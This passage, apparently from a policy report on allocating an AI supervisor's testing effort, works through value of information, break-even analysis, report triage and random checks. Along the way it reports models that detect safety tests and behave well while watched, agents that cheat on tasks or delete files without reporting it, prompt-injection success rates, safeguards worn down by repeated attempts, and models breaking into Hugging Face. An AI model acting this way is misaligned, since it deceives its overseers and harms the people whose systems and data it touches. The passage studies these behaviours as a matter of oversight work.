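An evaluation reduces harm only if someone acts on the result, so its worth depends on the decisions it can change. The *value of information* is how much better a decision is expected to be with the test result than without it.

Suppose a supervisor has to decide whether to delay a new model's release. The supervisor thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the model tends to break into outside computers when stuck on a task. Releasing a model with this tendency would cause £200 million of damage. A delay would give the developer time to fix the problem, but would cost £30 million in lost business and lost benefits to users, whether or not the problem exists.

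Without a test, the expected cost of releasing the model is

0.1 × £200 million = £20 million

which is less than the £30 million cost of a delay, so the supervisor should allow the release. With a perfect test, it would delay only the bad models, and the expected cost would fall to

0.1 × £30 million = £3 million

The perfect test is therefore worth £17 million, before subtracting what it costs to run. Real tests miss some bad models and raise false alarms about good ones:

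| Test | Bad models it catches | Good models it flags | Expected cost with the test (£ million) | Value of the test (£ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 3.0 | 17.0 |
| Good | 80% | 10% | 9.1 | 10.9 |
| Good, but half of the bad models it would catch notice it and behave well | 40% | 10% | 15.9 | 4.1 |
| Careless | 60% | 40% | 20.0 | 0 |

The careless test is worth nothing, although it catches more bad models than the test above it. A delay is worthwhile only if the chance of a bad model is above 15 percent, since 15 percent of £200 million is £30 million. When the careless test flags a model, the chance rises from 10 percent to

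(0.1 × 0.6) ÷ (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.4) ≈ 14 percent

So the supervisor should still allow the release. It has learned something true about the model, but no test result could change the decision.

A safety test can catch less when models notice it and behave well for that reason. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), the company reports that its newer models can often tell when someone is testing them. Models can recognise a test from inconsistent data or unrealistic responses from simulated tools. In the example, making the test realistic enough to restore its full catch rate would be worth £6.8 million, so it may be better to spend the next week improving an old test than adding a new one.

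A test is worth most when the decision is close. If the chance of a bad model were 1 percent, even a perfect test would be worth only £1.7 million, because the supervisor would nearly always be right to allow the release. At 90 percent it would be worth £3 million, because the supervisor should delay without a test, and only one model in ten would be delayed unnecessarily. The value peaks at £25.5 million when the chance is 15 percent. Where a supervisor already has good reason to think a model is dangerous, its staff should generally work on safeguards rather than gather more proof.

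A test's value also depends on who can act on the result. If a developer will release its model whatever the result and no regulator can stop it, the test has no value for that release. It may still inform other decisions, such as which model a hospital should avoid or whether legislators should grant new powers. Even a test that affects no current decision can help a team design a better one for the next model. To keep these reasons from justifying every test, a team can write down beforehand what it would do after each possible result. If the planned actions are all the same, it should find another decision that the test could affect or drop the test.

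The same reasoning applies to studies of the allocation itself. In 2010 the US Department of Homeland Security began installing full-body scanners at airports, at a cost of $1.2 billion a year. GAO had called a cost-benefit analysis important, but Mueller and Stewart (2011), in *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security*, found no sign that the department had done one. When GAO asked for a similar study of scanning every shipping container bound for the United States, the department answered that the study would place significant burdens on its resources. Mueller and Stewart thought a few skilled analysts could do it in a few months, or possibly a year. A study of the scanners with only a 1 percent chance of stopping a wasteful programme would have saved an expected $12 million a year, probably more than the analysts would have cost.

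### Break-even analysis

Calculating marginal value requires an estimate of how much harm a measure prevents, which is often missing. *Break-even analysis* works backwards from the cost to find how much harm the measure would have to prevent to be worth the money. Sunstein (2024) describes this for regulators as the question of how high the benefits would have to be to justify a rule. People can often judge whether a measure could plausibly prevent that much harm, even when they can't estimate the benefit directly.

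The Department of Homeland Security has used the method in much of its analysis of major counterterrorism rules, according to the National Academies' *Reducing the Threat of Improvised Explosive Device Attacks* (2018). RAND applied it to a rule on documents for people entering the United States by land, because the data were too poor for an ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

John Mueller, a political scientist, and Mark Stewart, an engineer, applied it to American counterterrorism as a whole. By their estimate, the United States was spending about $75 billion a year more on domestic counterterrorism than before the attacks of September 2001. The increase consisted of $50 billion in federal homeland security, $15 billion in intelligence, and $10 billion in state and local spending. They left out costs to private companies and the time passengers lose at airports, both of which would have weakened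 the case for the spending. Dividing the $75 billion by the damage from one attack gives the number of attacks the extra spending would have to prevent. The last column does the same for the FBI's $3 billion counterterrorism budget.

| Attack of the size of | Damage per attack | Attacks the extra $75 billion must prevent | Attacks the FBI's $3 billion must prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Fort Hood shooting, 2009 | $100 million | 750 a year | 30 a year |
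| The Boston Marathon bombing, 2013 | $500 million | 150 a year | 6 a year |
| The London bombings, 2005 | $5 billion | 15 a year | 6 every 10 years |
| 11 September 2001 | $200 billion | 1 every 2.7 years | 1 every 67 years |
| A nuclear bomb in central New York | $5 trillion | 1 every 67 years | 1 every 1,667 years |

These figures agree with the 2014 article. It gives 60 years for the FBI and an attack like the one in September 2001 because it assumes the FBI's work prevents only 90 percent of the damage.

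Mueller and Stewart's best-known figure is harder to defend. They wrote in *Terror, Security, and Money* (2011) that the extra spending would have to thwart 1,667 attacks of $100 million a year. But preventing that many would save $167 billion, more than twice the cost. They got 1,667 by dividing the cost by $100 million and then by 0.45, their assumed reduction in risk. That is the number of attacks that would have to threaten the country, of which the spending would have to prevent 750. The same correction lowers their British figure from 111 to 50 and their Canadian one from 42 to 19. Their Australian figure of 29 contains another error, since it matches the country's spending in Australian dollars. In American dollars, it would be 24 attacks threatened and 11 prevented.

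The spending is still not justified after these corrections, because it would have to prevent 750 attacks a year, or more than two a day. Mueller and Stewart counted 54 cases of Islamist terrorists who planned or carried out violence in the United States in the twelve years after September 2001. If each case would otherwise have caused $500 million of damage, the total would have been $27 billion, less than five months of the extra spending. They also cite an FBI estimate that only one terrorism case in four leads to terrorism charges. Four times as many cases would still be only 18 a year, far below the 150 attacks of that size that the spending would need to prevent.

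#### Deterrence and dread

One reply is that a list of plots leaves out people who never began one because they expected to fail. The break-even number already counts deterred attacks as prevented, but deterrence makes it harder to call that number implausible. Mueller and Stewart answer that there were few plots in the months after September 2001, before the new measures were in place, and that a determined terrorist could always find another target. The low number of early plots is only weak evidence against deterrence, because the public was unusually watchful and the authorities were already hunting for accomplices. Still, to justify the spending by itself, deterrence would have to prevent well over a hundred attacks the size of the Boston bombing every year.

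Another reply is that terrorism frightens people more than car accidents do, so preventing it is worth more. A study for the Department of Homeland Security suggested valuing lives lost to terrorism at twice the usual $6 million to $7 million. Doubling the value makes little difference for the attacks of September 2001, because lives account for only $20 billion of the estimated $200 billion in damage. The break-even rate moves from one such attack every 2.7 years to one every 2.9. For a shooting like Fort Hood, where deaths and injuries account for almost all the damage, doubling the value roughly halves the break-even rate of 750.

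Dread can also cause damage. The attacks of 2001 led to expensive wars, which Mueller and Stewart leave out of their main calculation. If one such attack led to a war that cost $3 trillion, the extra security spending would break even if it prevented one such attack every 43 years, which many people would find believable. Mueller and Stewart reply that the United States increased its security spending and went to war as well. That shows the spending did not replace the wars after the first attack, but preventing a second attack might still have avoided the cost of another war.

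Their case is therefore strongest against spending aimed at small attacks, and it depends on how likely one thinks the largest attacks are. Although they object to the total spending, they consider hardened cockpit doors worthwhile and prefer the FBI to air marshals and body scanners, which together cost nearly as much. Investigators can turn to any kind of plot as threats change, while a scanner deals only with what people carry onto aircraft. The comparison suggests that a supervisor should give extra weight to staff and tools that it can move between harms.

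The method can also support spending. Conversable Economist's *Putting terrorism risks in context* (2014) describes a city whose police would have to save about 185 lives a year to justify their budget. The city had about 300 homicides and a similar number of road deaths a year, so it is easy to believe that without any police these deaths would rise by at least 185.

#### A break-even test for AI teams

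Suppose a supervisor's team on biological weapons costs £1 million a year. In the invented figures used earlier for scoring harms, AI-assisted biological attacks had an expected loss of £10 million a year, so the team breaks even if it reduces the risk by a tenth. If attackers chose their moment well, the expected loss could be 50 times as large, and the team would break even by reducing the risk by 0.2 percent.

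Almost any team working to prevent a catastrophe can therefore claim to break even, so the test does little to show which catastrophe should get the next week of effort. It is more useful for everyday harms. A fraud team that costs £1 million a year has to prevent at least that much fraud each year, and a manager may be able to tell within a year or two whether it has. *The Benefit-Cost Analysis of Security Focused Regulations* found that the Department of Homeland Security's break-even analyses contained important unstated assumptions. An AI supervisor can avoid this by printing the assumed damage and the required reduction side by side, so that readers can change either.

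### Subtracting what others already do

Work by other organisations lowers the marginal value of repeating it. In the two-domain example, suppose that developers and outside evaluators have already spent 30 weeks on hospitals, doing work as good as the supervisor's. The remaining hospital loss is then £8.9 million instead of £40 million, and another week there would remove less than half a million. The supervisor should spend all 40 of its weeks on fraud, which would remove £33.0 million of loss. If it ignored the others' work and kept to the 22 and 18 split, it would remove only £25.0 million. The £8 million difference is several times what it would lose by dividing its time only roughly.

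The supervisor may have good reasons to discount others' work. A developer has an interest in a clean result, and an outside evaluator may lack access to the model's reasoning or to a version without safeguards. If the supervisor values those 30 weeks at only 10 of its own, hospitals should get about 10 weeks and fraud 30. The supervisor can directly check how far to trust the developer's tests by repeating a small sample of them.

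#### Who tests what in 2026

Developers do much of the testing themselves, including for the four risks named in the EU's Code. According to AIAIAI.FYI, OpenAI's system includes static tests, monitoring during training and internal use, and automated auditing agents that search for misbehaviour. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), a safety report on its November models, covers capability tests for the three categories its framework tracks, including cybersecurity.

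Public institutes often test the same domains. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published two weeks after OpenAI's report, describes a simulated company network called Zero Energy. The institute's staff did not plant a route into the network, so a model had to find one itself. Both models succeeded, although the institute called the network its hardest cyber range to date.

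The overlap may still be useful. The institute tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off, which shows what they could do for someone who got past the safeguards. It also used a network that developers had not designed. A new, harder test can reveal something that five more tests at the old level could not. But the models have now solved the hardest range, so the institute would learn very little from running them through easier ones again.

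National institutes could avoid some repetition by agreeing to divide the work. The British and American institutes signed an agreement on joint testing in 2024 and tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI together later that year. One institute could lead on cyber attacks and another on biology, with each repeating a few of the other's tests. This works only while the institutes share their results and continue operating, so each should keep enough specialists to take over a domain if its partner stops.

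No public count seems to show how the evaluations by all these bodies divide among harms. There is still a clear risk that they crowd onto the same ones, because the companies' frameworks and the EU Code name many of the same severe harms, and evaluators are likely to build tests for harms that already have a definition and a customer. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) warns that efforts to manage AI risks better may duplicate one another unless someone maps the open problems systematically. A supervisor can make a basic map with harm domains down the side, evaluators across the top, and in each cell the date of the last test and whether anyone outside the developer has seen the details. An empty row for fraud would be a better reason to act than another high score for cyber attacks.

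Published results already allow a partial count of how much testing each harm receives. Gray Swan, a security company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, and the tracker has reports on 78 models. The company has tested 54 models on how well they refuse to help with chemical and biological weapons, but only 20 on how often they cheat on tasks. The tracker's nine risk areas include bias, manipulation and loss of control, and none has fraud in its name. A supervisor relying on the tracker would know much more about some harms than others, though one company's choices can't represent the whole field.

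#### Automated testing

Automation also changes what people should do with their time. The AI Security Institute uses a language model to read the records of its evaluations and mark where the tested model cheated. Staff refined this monitor several times to reduce false alarms, and compared its results with cases people had found by hand to estimate how many it misses. Because it still misses some, the institute treats its figures as lower bounds. Human readers could check a sample of the records and spend the rest of their time designing tests.

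When automation makes staff more productive in a domain, it can be right to spend less staff time there. If software doubled the effect of a week's work on hospitals from 5 to 10 percent, the best number of weeks on hospitals in the example would fall from about 18 to 16, because the team would have removed most of the hospital loss sooner and could move to fraud earlier. The total reduction would rise from £43.5 million to £53.3 million.

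### Choosing models as well as harms

Gray Swan's results suggest that the choice of which models to test can matter as much as the choice of which harms to test for. Supervisors that argue at length about harms may give less thought to models. Gray Swan's cheating test measures how often an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks somewhat independently, fools the scoring system or crosses a boundary it should respect. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repetitions of each variant. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a large file another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

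| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models (Google) | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The highest cheating rate is nearly 80 times the lowest. If each model did a million similar tasks, Gemini 3.8 Flash would cheat on 628,000 and GPT-6.2 Astra on 8,000. If a week of work persuaded a developer to remove 5 percent of the cheating, it would prevent 31,400 cases with the first model and 400 with the second. Assuming the cases were equally harmful, people would have to use GPT-6.2 Astra almost 80 times as much for a week spent on it to prevent as much harm. A supervisor that examined only the most capable models would miss most of this difference.

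Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2 to 7.8 percent for Claude Opus 5.5's rate, so the order of the models near the top is uncertain. An error of that size could not explain the gap between the top and bottom models, however. Models that recognise tests may also cheat more in ordinary use than in Gray Swan's scenarios. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. It keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data, which makes the results harder for outsiders to check.

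A supervisor also needs a separate list of the worst models for each harm. Google's models, which did poorly on cheating, did best against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that attackers succeeded within 15 different attacks 2.3 percent of the time against Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3 percent of the time against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. The supervisor should probably spend the next week on Nvidia's model if the concern is prompt injection, or on Grok or the older Gemini if it is cheating.

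The number of attempts matters too. Gray Swan's testers got past the safeguards against biological misuse in 2.9 percent of single attempts with GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2 percent with Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts succeeded independently, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 95 percent chance of getting through at least once on the first model and over 99 percent on the second. Repeated attempts are not independent, since a model that refuses one version of a request will often refuse the next, but InternetUA reports that Gray Swan found safeguards weakening under sustained pressure. The choice between these two models therefore matters a lot for casual misuse but perhaps very little for a determined offender. A supervisor concerned about determined offenders should compare success rates after many attempts.

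Before assigning staff to the worst-scoring model, a supervisor needs to know how many people still use it and for what. Google's newer Gemini 4 models cheat far less than Gemini 3.8 Flash, so if most users have already switched, a week spent on the older model would prevent little harm. Asking developers for usage figures takes much less work than running a new evaluation, and the answer could change how the supervisor spends its next several weeks.

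## Handling incoming reports and keeping some checks random

A supervisor has to handle incoming reports as well as run planned evaluations. Customers complain about chatbots, developers report incidents, and engineers send tips about tests their employers skipped. Some of these reports concern harms the supervisor had not thought of, so it can't ignore them. But people decide for themselves what to report, and they can easily send more than the staff can investigate.

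### Channels open in 2026

By August 2026 the EU's AI Office had three tools for outsiders to report suspected breaches of the AI Act. Providers of the most advanced models must also report serious incidents to the office.

| Channel | Who uses it | What it covers | Anonymous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint tool | Any person or organisation | AI systems that only the Office supervises | No |
| Downstream-provider channel | Companies that build products on another company's general-purpose model | Breaches of the rules for those models | No |
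| Whistleblower tool | People with a professional connection to a provider | Breaches within the Office's remit | Yes |
| Serious incident reports | Providers of the most advanced models | Serious incidents and possible remedies | No |

The complaint tool is open to the most people, but it does not cover every breach of the AI Act. Only the Office supervises systems whose makers also developed the underlying model, and systems inside the largest online platforms and search engines. Most other complaints belong with national authorities. According to the European Commission's *AI Act Complaint Tool*, people also cannot use the form to report breaches of the rules for general-purpose models. So an independent researcher who discovers that a developer skipped a required risk assessment cannot use any of the three tools to report it, unless the researcher has a professional tie to the developer.

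The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) lets companies that build on someone else's model complain about those breaches. But they have to sign a complaint against a supplier they depend on. The Commission keeps the personal data for ten years after it closes the file, and the supplier can read the file to defend itself. PPC Land expects these conditions to affect how often companies complain, so a low number of complaints would be poor evidence that suppliers obey the rules.

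Insiders can stay anonymous and still answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox, according to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. However, the Law Society of Ireland's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act* notes that EU law protects them against retaliation for reports about the AI Act only from 2 August 2026. If tips increased that autumn, the new protection may have been the reason.

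Developers' own reports depend on what the law counts as an incident. The EU AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The European Commission issued a form for these reports in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. OpenAI told the AI Office about the July break-in at Hugging Face. Herbosch argued in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) that the Act required a report in that case but may not in future ones.

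California, New York and Illinois have also passed laws on incident reporting by frontier developers, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's law did not cover the Hugging Face break-in, as Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, so the break-in was reportable in the EU but not in California. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) write in *Trust but Verify* that the way California sorts incident information is one of the early choices that will shape how the state manages AI risks for years.

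For everyday harms, the EU's incident reports will come much later. Pinsent Masons lists incident reporting among the duties the EU has postponed for high-risk systems, such as recruitment software. These duties now start in December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for those inside regulated products. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), stand-alone systems already on the market by December 2027 will face the new requirements only if someone substantially modifies them. A supervisor that waited for incident reports about discrimination would get few before 2028, and perhaps none about the systems that have been in use the longest.

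### How many reports there are

The AI Office does not seem to have published how many reports it receives, but public databases give some idea of the possible volume. The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, which collects events automatically from the news, grew from about 17,048 entries in mid-September 2026 to about 19,565 in early December, or by roughly 1,000 a month. If each entry took one specialist a week to investigate, forty specialists with no other duties could deal with about one in six.

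Most entries need much less than a week. Those from early December include Elon Musk's warning that AI could threaten humanity and a talk by the Greek prime minister about deepfakes, both of which the monitor classes as hazards. They also include a break-in at Canadian government networks that exposed 125,000 documents. Before an investigation can start, a person or software has to separate warnings and talks from events like the break-in.

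The AI Incident Database, which has human editors, grows much more slowly. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, counted 148 new incidents from May to July 2026. Atherton's earlier roundups cover 101 from August to October 2025 and 108 from November to January, and the numbering implies 109 from February to April. Part of the apparent rise to 148 comes from a single search. Atherton had noticed reports of fake videos around an election in Kosovo and worked backwards through the local news. At least 15 of the 148 incidents concern Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people, and the search produced 14 of the 25 incidents in the political influence group.

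Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs, and the same caution applies to the gaps. Fraud is the largest of the database's ten groups, with 27 incidents, while no group is devoted to biological weapons. A supervisor that allocated its effort by these counts would do nothing about biological weapons, even if the risk of an attack were growing.

### Four ways to work through a queue

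Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca (2025), in *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models*, simulated a supervisor that receives twice as much work as it can do. Each run lasted 15 months. The supervisor spent the first three observing the reports, and its capacity was then half the average monthly workload from that period. Cebrian and colleagues ran the simulation 100 times for each of four policies:

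- first come, first served
- random order
- priority, which favours the reports with the highest scores
- priority with diversity, which also gives credit for covering different types of risk

The priority score is

log(1 + accessibility × damage)

where accessibility, from 0 to 1, is how easily people could encounter or exploit the problem. The logarithm compresses large differences. With an accessibility of 0.5, a report with a damage of 100 scores 3.9 and one with a damage of 10,000 scores 8.5.

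| Policy | Average damage of handled reports | Average work per report | Damage per unit of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 181 | 8.6 | 21 |
| Random | 205 | 8.2 | 25 |
| Priority | 559 | 11.2 | 50 |
| Priority with diversity | 458 | 9.7 | 47 |

The first two columns of figures come from Cebrian and colleagues, and the third is their ratio. Reports handled under the priority policy had about three times the damage of those handled under first come, first served. Neither of the first two policies takes damage into account, so the gap between 181 and 205 is probably mostly due to chance.

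The last column matters most to a supervisor with a fixed number of staff. Per unit of work, priority with diversity does only about 5 percent worse than priority alone. The gap is much larger per report, but the reports chosen by priority alone also take more work. The 5 percent loss is small given that adding diversity covers more kinds of harm, especially when the scores are rough guesses.

First come, first served also delays serious reports. If reviewers can handle only half the reports that arrive, the waiting time grows by a month every month. After a year, a new report of a serious flaw would wait a year before anyone opened it, and by then the developer might have withdrawn the model.

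A supervisor should use the score only to rank reports. Under the priority policy as Cebrian and colleagues write it, the supervisor instead chooses the set of reports with the highest *total* score that fits its capacity. Suppose it can handle either five small reports, each with an accessibility of 0.7 and a damage of 100, or one large report with an accessibility of 0.3 and a damage of 100,000. The small reports score 4.3 each, or 21 together, and the large one scores 10.3. The supervisor would choose the five small reports, even though the large one involves 200 times their combined damage. The simulated supervisor, however, seems to have taken the highest scores first, since it ended up with more laborious reports than under the other policies.

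#### The built-in advantage for experts

The simulation cannot show that experts report more serious problems than ordinary users, because Cebrian and colleagues assumed it. They drew each report's features from distributions that depended on its source:

| Source | Reports a month | Average accessibility | Damage scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users | 25 | 0.71 | 100 |
| Organised public testing | 12 | 0.50 | 200 |
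| Experts | 5 | 0.29 | 500 |

They also made extreme damage more likely in expert reports. Together these choices make the average expert report at least ten times as damaging as the average user report. The lower accessibility of the problems experts report offsets only part of this difference. If all three sources had the same damage inputs, the priority policy would favour reports from ordinary users, because the problems they report are easier to run into.

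The assumption may be right for some harms. A biologist is more likely than a casual user to notice that a model has revealed a dangerous step. But thousands of small frauds can do more total damage than a single exotic flaw, and the simulation doesn't give a report extra credit when many other people have sent the same one. A supervisor should estimate damage separately for each type of harm, using closed cases of that type, and avoid adding points just because the sender is an expert.

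#### Reporters who give up

Cebrian and colleagues then let the supervisor's choices affect later reports. Each source has an incentive to report, which changes every month:

new incentive = old incentive × (1 + *γ*(*π* − *β*))

Here *π* is the share of the source's reports that the supervisor handled, *β* is the share the source expected it to handle, and *γ* is how quickly people react. The incentive stays between 0.5 and 1.5. Suppose users expect the supervisor to handle half their reports, but it handles a fifth, and *γ* is 0.5. Their incentive then falls by 15 percent a month and reaches the lower limit after five months. If the supervisor handles four fifths of the experts' reports, the experts' incentive reaches the upper limit after three months.

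Each type of harm also becomes rarer as the supervisor handles more reports about it, and gradually returns when the supervisor neglects it. In the simulation, experts reported more over time and the other two groups reported less. Security and alignment problems declined, while poor content moderation and bad user experience came back.

A supervisor in this position would receive fewer complaints about content moderation while moderation was getting worse, and might wrongly conclude that it could move staff elsewhere. This pattern again follows from the simulation's assumptions, since only ordinary users report those two problems in it, and nobody has measured how quickly people stop writing to an AI regulator. Still, the supervisor can easily guard against it by answering every report, telling people what happened to theirs, and reserving some staff time for each source.

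#### A test on real conversations

Cebrian and colleagues also applied their method to WildChat, a collection of about a million conversations with ChatGPT from 2023 and 2024. They used the 152,296 conversations that contained toxic content and compared only two policies, priority and first come, first served. The priority policy handled high-scoring conversations early and milder ones later.

This is weaker support than the size of the dataset suggests. Nobody had sent these conversations to a supervisor. Cebrian and colleagues calculated damage from the scores of software that detects insults, threats and other toxic language, so a polite conversation about making a nerve agent could count as almost harmless. They measured accessibility by the number of turns in a conversation. The test confirms that sorting by score puts high scores first when real data are as uneven as these. It does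 not show whether the scores measure harm, or whether handling the reports would have prevented any.

### Why some checks should be random

Sorting reports better cannot help with harms that nobody reports. A rejected job applicant rarely learns that software ranked the applications, let alone that it marked down people from one district. Someone who receives slightly wrong medical advice may never connect it with later harm. To find such faults, a supervisor has to examine some systems that nobody has complained about, and choosing them at random keeps the supervisor's expectations from influencing the selection.

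If a share *p* of systems have a fault, and every check of a faulty system finds it, the chance that *n* random checks find at least one is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If 5 percent of systems have a fault, 20 random checks have a 64 percent chance of finding at least one faulty system, and 59 checks have a 95 percent chance. So if 59 random checks find nothing, the supervisor can be fairly confident that fewer than 5 percent of systems have the fault.

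To have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one faulty system, a supervisor needs 59 random checks if the fault is in 5 percent of systems, 299 if it is in 1 percent, and nearly 3,000 if it is in one in a thousand. Imperfect tests raise these numbers. If each check detects the fault only 60 percent of the time when it is present, the 5 percent case takes 99 checks instead of 59. Random checks are therefore a good way to discover common faults that people overlook, but a poor way to look for the one model in a thousand that might cause a disaster.

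Random checks also correct records that mostly reflect where a supervisor has looked. Suppose 10 percent of recruitment systems and 10 percent of lending systems discriminate. In the first year, the supervisor checks 80 recruitment systems and 20 lending systems, and finds eight faults in recruitment and two in lending. If it divides the next year's checks in proportion to those faults, it will again check 80 and 20, and will probably find about the same number of faults in each. The records will seem to support this division every year, although both kinds of system discriminate at the same rate.

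The supervisor could notice this by dividing the number of faults by the number of checks. It can't do the same with complaints because it doesn't know how many people had a problem and stayed silent. A random sample avoids this problem because the supervisor knows each item's chance of selection. If it opens a random one in twenty of the reports it had set aside as minor and finds three serious ones, it can estimate that about 60 of the set-aside reports were serious. With only three found, the true number could easily be anywhere from 12 to 175, but even 12 would be a reason to examine the scoring.

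Sampling the reports reveals scoring mistakes, but finding unreported harms requires sampling the systems themselves or their use. The supervisor needs a list to draw that sample from. Developers could supply a random selection of conversations from their logs, with personal details removed. Because these conversations have already taken place, the model cannot detect that it is being tested. No equivalent list exists for open-weight models that people run on their own computers.

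Going by the simulation's averages per unit of work, a supervisor that spent a tenth of its time on random reports and the rest on priority ones would handle roughly 5 percent less damage than one that used priority alone. That loss seems reasonable in exchange for finding out whether the priorities are right. Managers may find random checks hard to defend, because most find nothing. The EU's rules add to this difficulty. As Orrick explains, the AI Office can reclaim its costs where it establishes that a system broke the rules, so it has to pay from its own budget for checks that find no violation.

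### What targeted inspections have achieved elsewhere

No AI supervisor seems to have compared random with targeted checks, but other inspectors have. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, studied a workplace inspection programme run by the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration. The agency listed workplaces with high injury rates but could not visit them all, so it chose some at random. The workplaces it left out show what would have happened at the others without an inspection.

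Each inspection prevented an average of 2.4 serious injuries over the next five years, a 9 percent reduction. Johnson, Levine and Toffel then used machine learning to predict which workplaces would benefit most from an inspection. They estimated that the agency could have prevented more than twice as many injuries by inspecting those workplaces. It would have done nearly as well by inspecting the workplaces with the most predicted injuries. Either rule would have been worth over $1 billion to society in the decade they studied.

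The second rule is easier to apply because it requires only a forecast of harm, and a supervisor usually knows more about how much harm there is than about how much a check would prevent. The two rules gave similar results here presumably because an inspector can fix similar things in most workplaces. AI harms differ more in how much oversight can reduce them, so the second rule is safer for choosing within a harm domain, such as among recruitment systems, than for choosing between fraud and biological weapons.

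The gains from better targeting are estimates, since the agency never tried the new rules. But nobody could have made these estimates without the random selection. If the agency had always gone to the workplaces that worried it most, injuries might have fallen afterwards only because an unusually bad year was over.

In the summer of 2020, Greece could test only some arriving travellers for the coronavirus. *Efficient and targeted COVID-19 border testing via reinforcement learning* (Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues, 2021) describes Eva, a system that combined targeting and exploration to choose whom to test. Eva used forms that travellers filled in before arrival to group them by features such as where they came from and their age. It sent most tests to groups in which earlier tests had found many infections, but also tested groups with little test data, in case their infection rates were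 higher than expected.

Bastani and colleagues estimate that Eva found 1.85 times as many infected travellers without symptoms as random testing would have, so random testing would have needed 85 percent more tests to find as many. At the peak of the season, Eva found two to four times as many. It also found 1.25 to 1.45 times as many as policies based on each country's published figures for cases, deaths and positive tests would have, because those figures predicted infections among travellers poorly.

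An AI supervisor's complaint statistics resemble the published figures, because both depend on who comes forward and how much each place records. The Greek result is a reason for the supervisor to rely on its own checks once it has enough of them. That result is an estimate, because Bastani and colleagues compared Eva with models of the other policies rather than running all the policies side by side. Greece also had a standard laboratory test that gave results quickly enough to guide the next choice. A team that needs six weeks for each evaluation would learn far more slowly, and the AI models might change before it had learned much. Automated checks of usage logs come closer to the Greek conditions.

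### Deterring developers

Checks can also prevent violations before they happen, if developers expect them. Suppose that a developer gains *g* by breaking a rule, keeps that gain even if the supervisor finds out, and then pays a penalty *F*. If the chance of detection is *p*, the expected penalty is *pF*. A developer that cares only about money will obey the rule when

*p* > *g*/*F*

Under the AI Act, the maximum fine for a model provider with a turnover below €500 million is €15 million. If such a company could save €3 million by skipping a required risk assessment, the chance of detection would have to exceed 3 ÷ 15, or 20 percent, for the fine to deter it. With 30 such companies, the supervisor would have to check more than six at random each year if a check always reveals a missing assessment, and more than ten if it does so only 60 percent of the time.

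Records can reduce the number of checks. If a developer has to keep its test records for three years, and the supervisor has a 10 percent chance of finding the violation in each of them, the total chance is

1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27 percent

This is enough to deter the company in the example. The supervisor can also take away the gain by making the company withdraw the model until it has done the assessment. If that cancelled the €3 million saving, the required chance would fall to 3 ÷ (15 + 3), or about 17 percent.

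If a supervisor checks only the companies people complain about, a developer with no complaints against it has almost no chance of being caught. Making some checks random gives every developer some reason to obey, much as random schedules keep outside attackers from finding a safe moment.

The condition has several limits. The fines are maximums, and a company will consider what it expects to pay. If it expects €5 million, the chance of detection would have to exceed 60 percent. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is 3 percent, or €600 million. If launching a model two months before a rival were worth €700 million, no fine under this rule could deter the company even if detection were certain, and the supervisor would have to rely on its power to restrict or recall the model. Fines also don't deter violations that a company doesn't know it is committing, as when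 models broke into Hugging Face without any decision by OpenAI to let them.

Heavy penalties can also discourage companies from reporting their own incidents. In the example, a company that hides a violation with a 20 percent chance of detection expects to pay €3 million. It will report the violation only if it expects the resulting fines, lawsuits and bad publicity to cost less than that. act legal notes that, according to the Commission, reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which lowers the cost of reporting. The supervisor can also promise much smaller fines to companies that report promptly, and can use random checks to find those that don't.

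## Checking, defending and revising the allocation

Every allocation depends on estimates that are partly guesses, so a supervisor should find out which guesses matter before adopting an allocation. *Sensitivity analysis* means recomputing the allocation under different assumptions to see which ones change it. The National Research Council told the US Department of Homeland Security to do at least this much for any risk model the department could not validate. One analyst needed only a few hours to run such a test on the 2006 city grants.

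### Which estimates change the plan

The levelled plan was based on assumed losses of £100 million for hospitals, £60 million for banks, £40 million for universities and £10 million for museums. The table shows the best coverage with the same 1.5 units when each loss is doubled in turn. The last two columns give the expected loss from a well-informed attacker, first if the supervisor corrects its plan and then if it keeps the original one.

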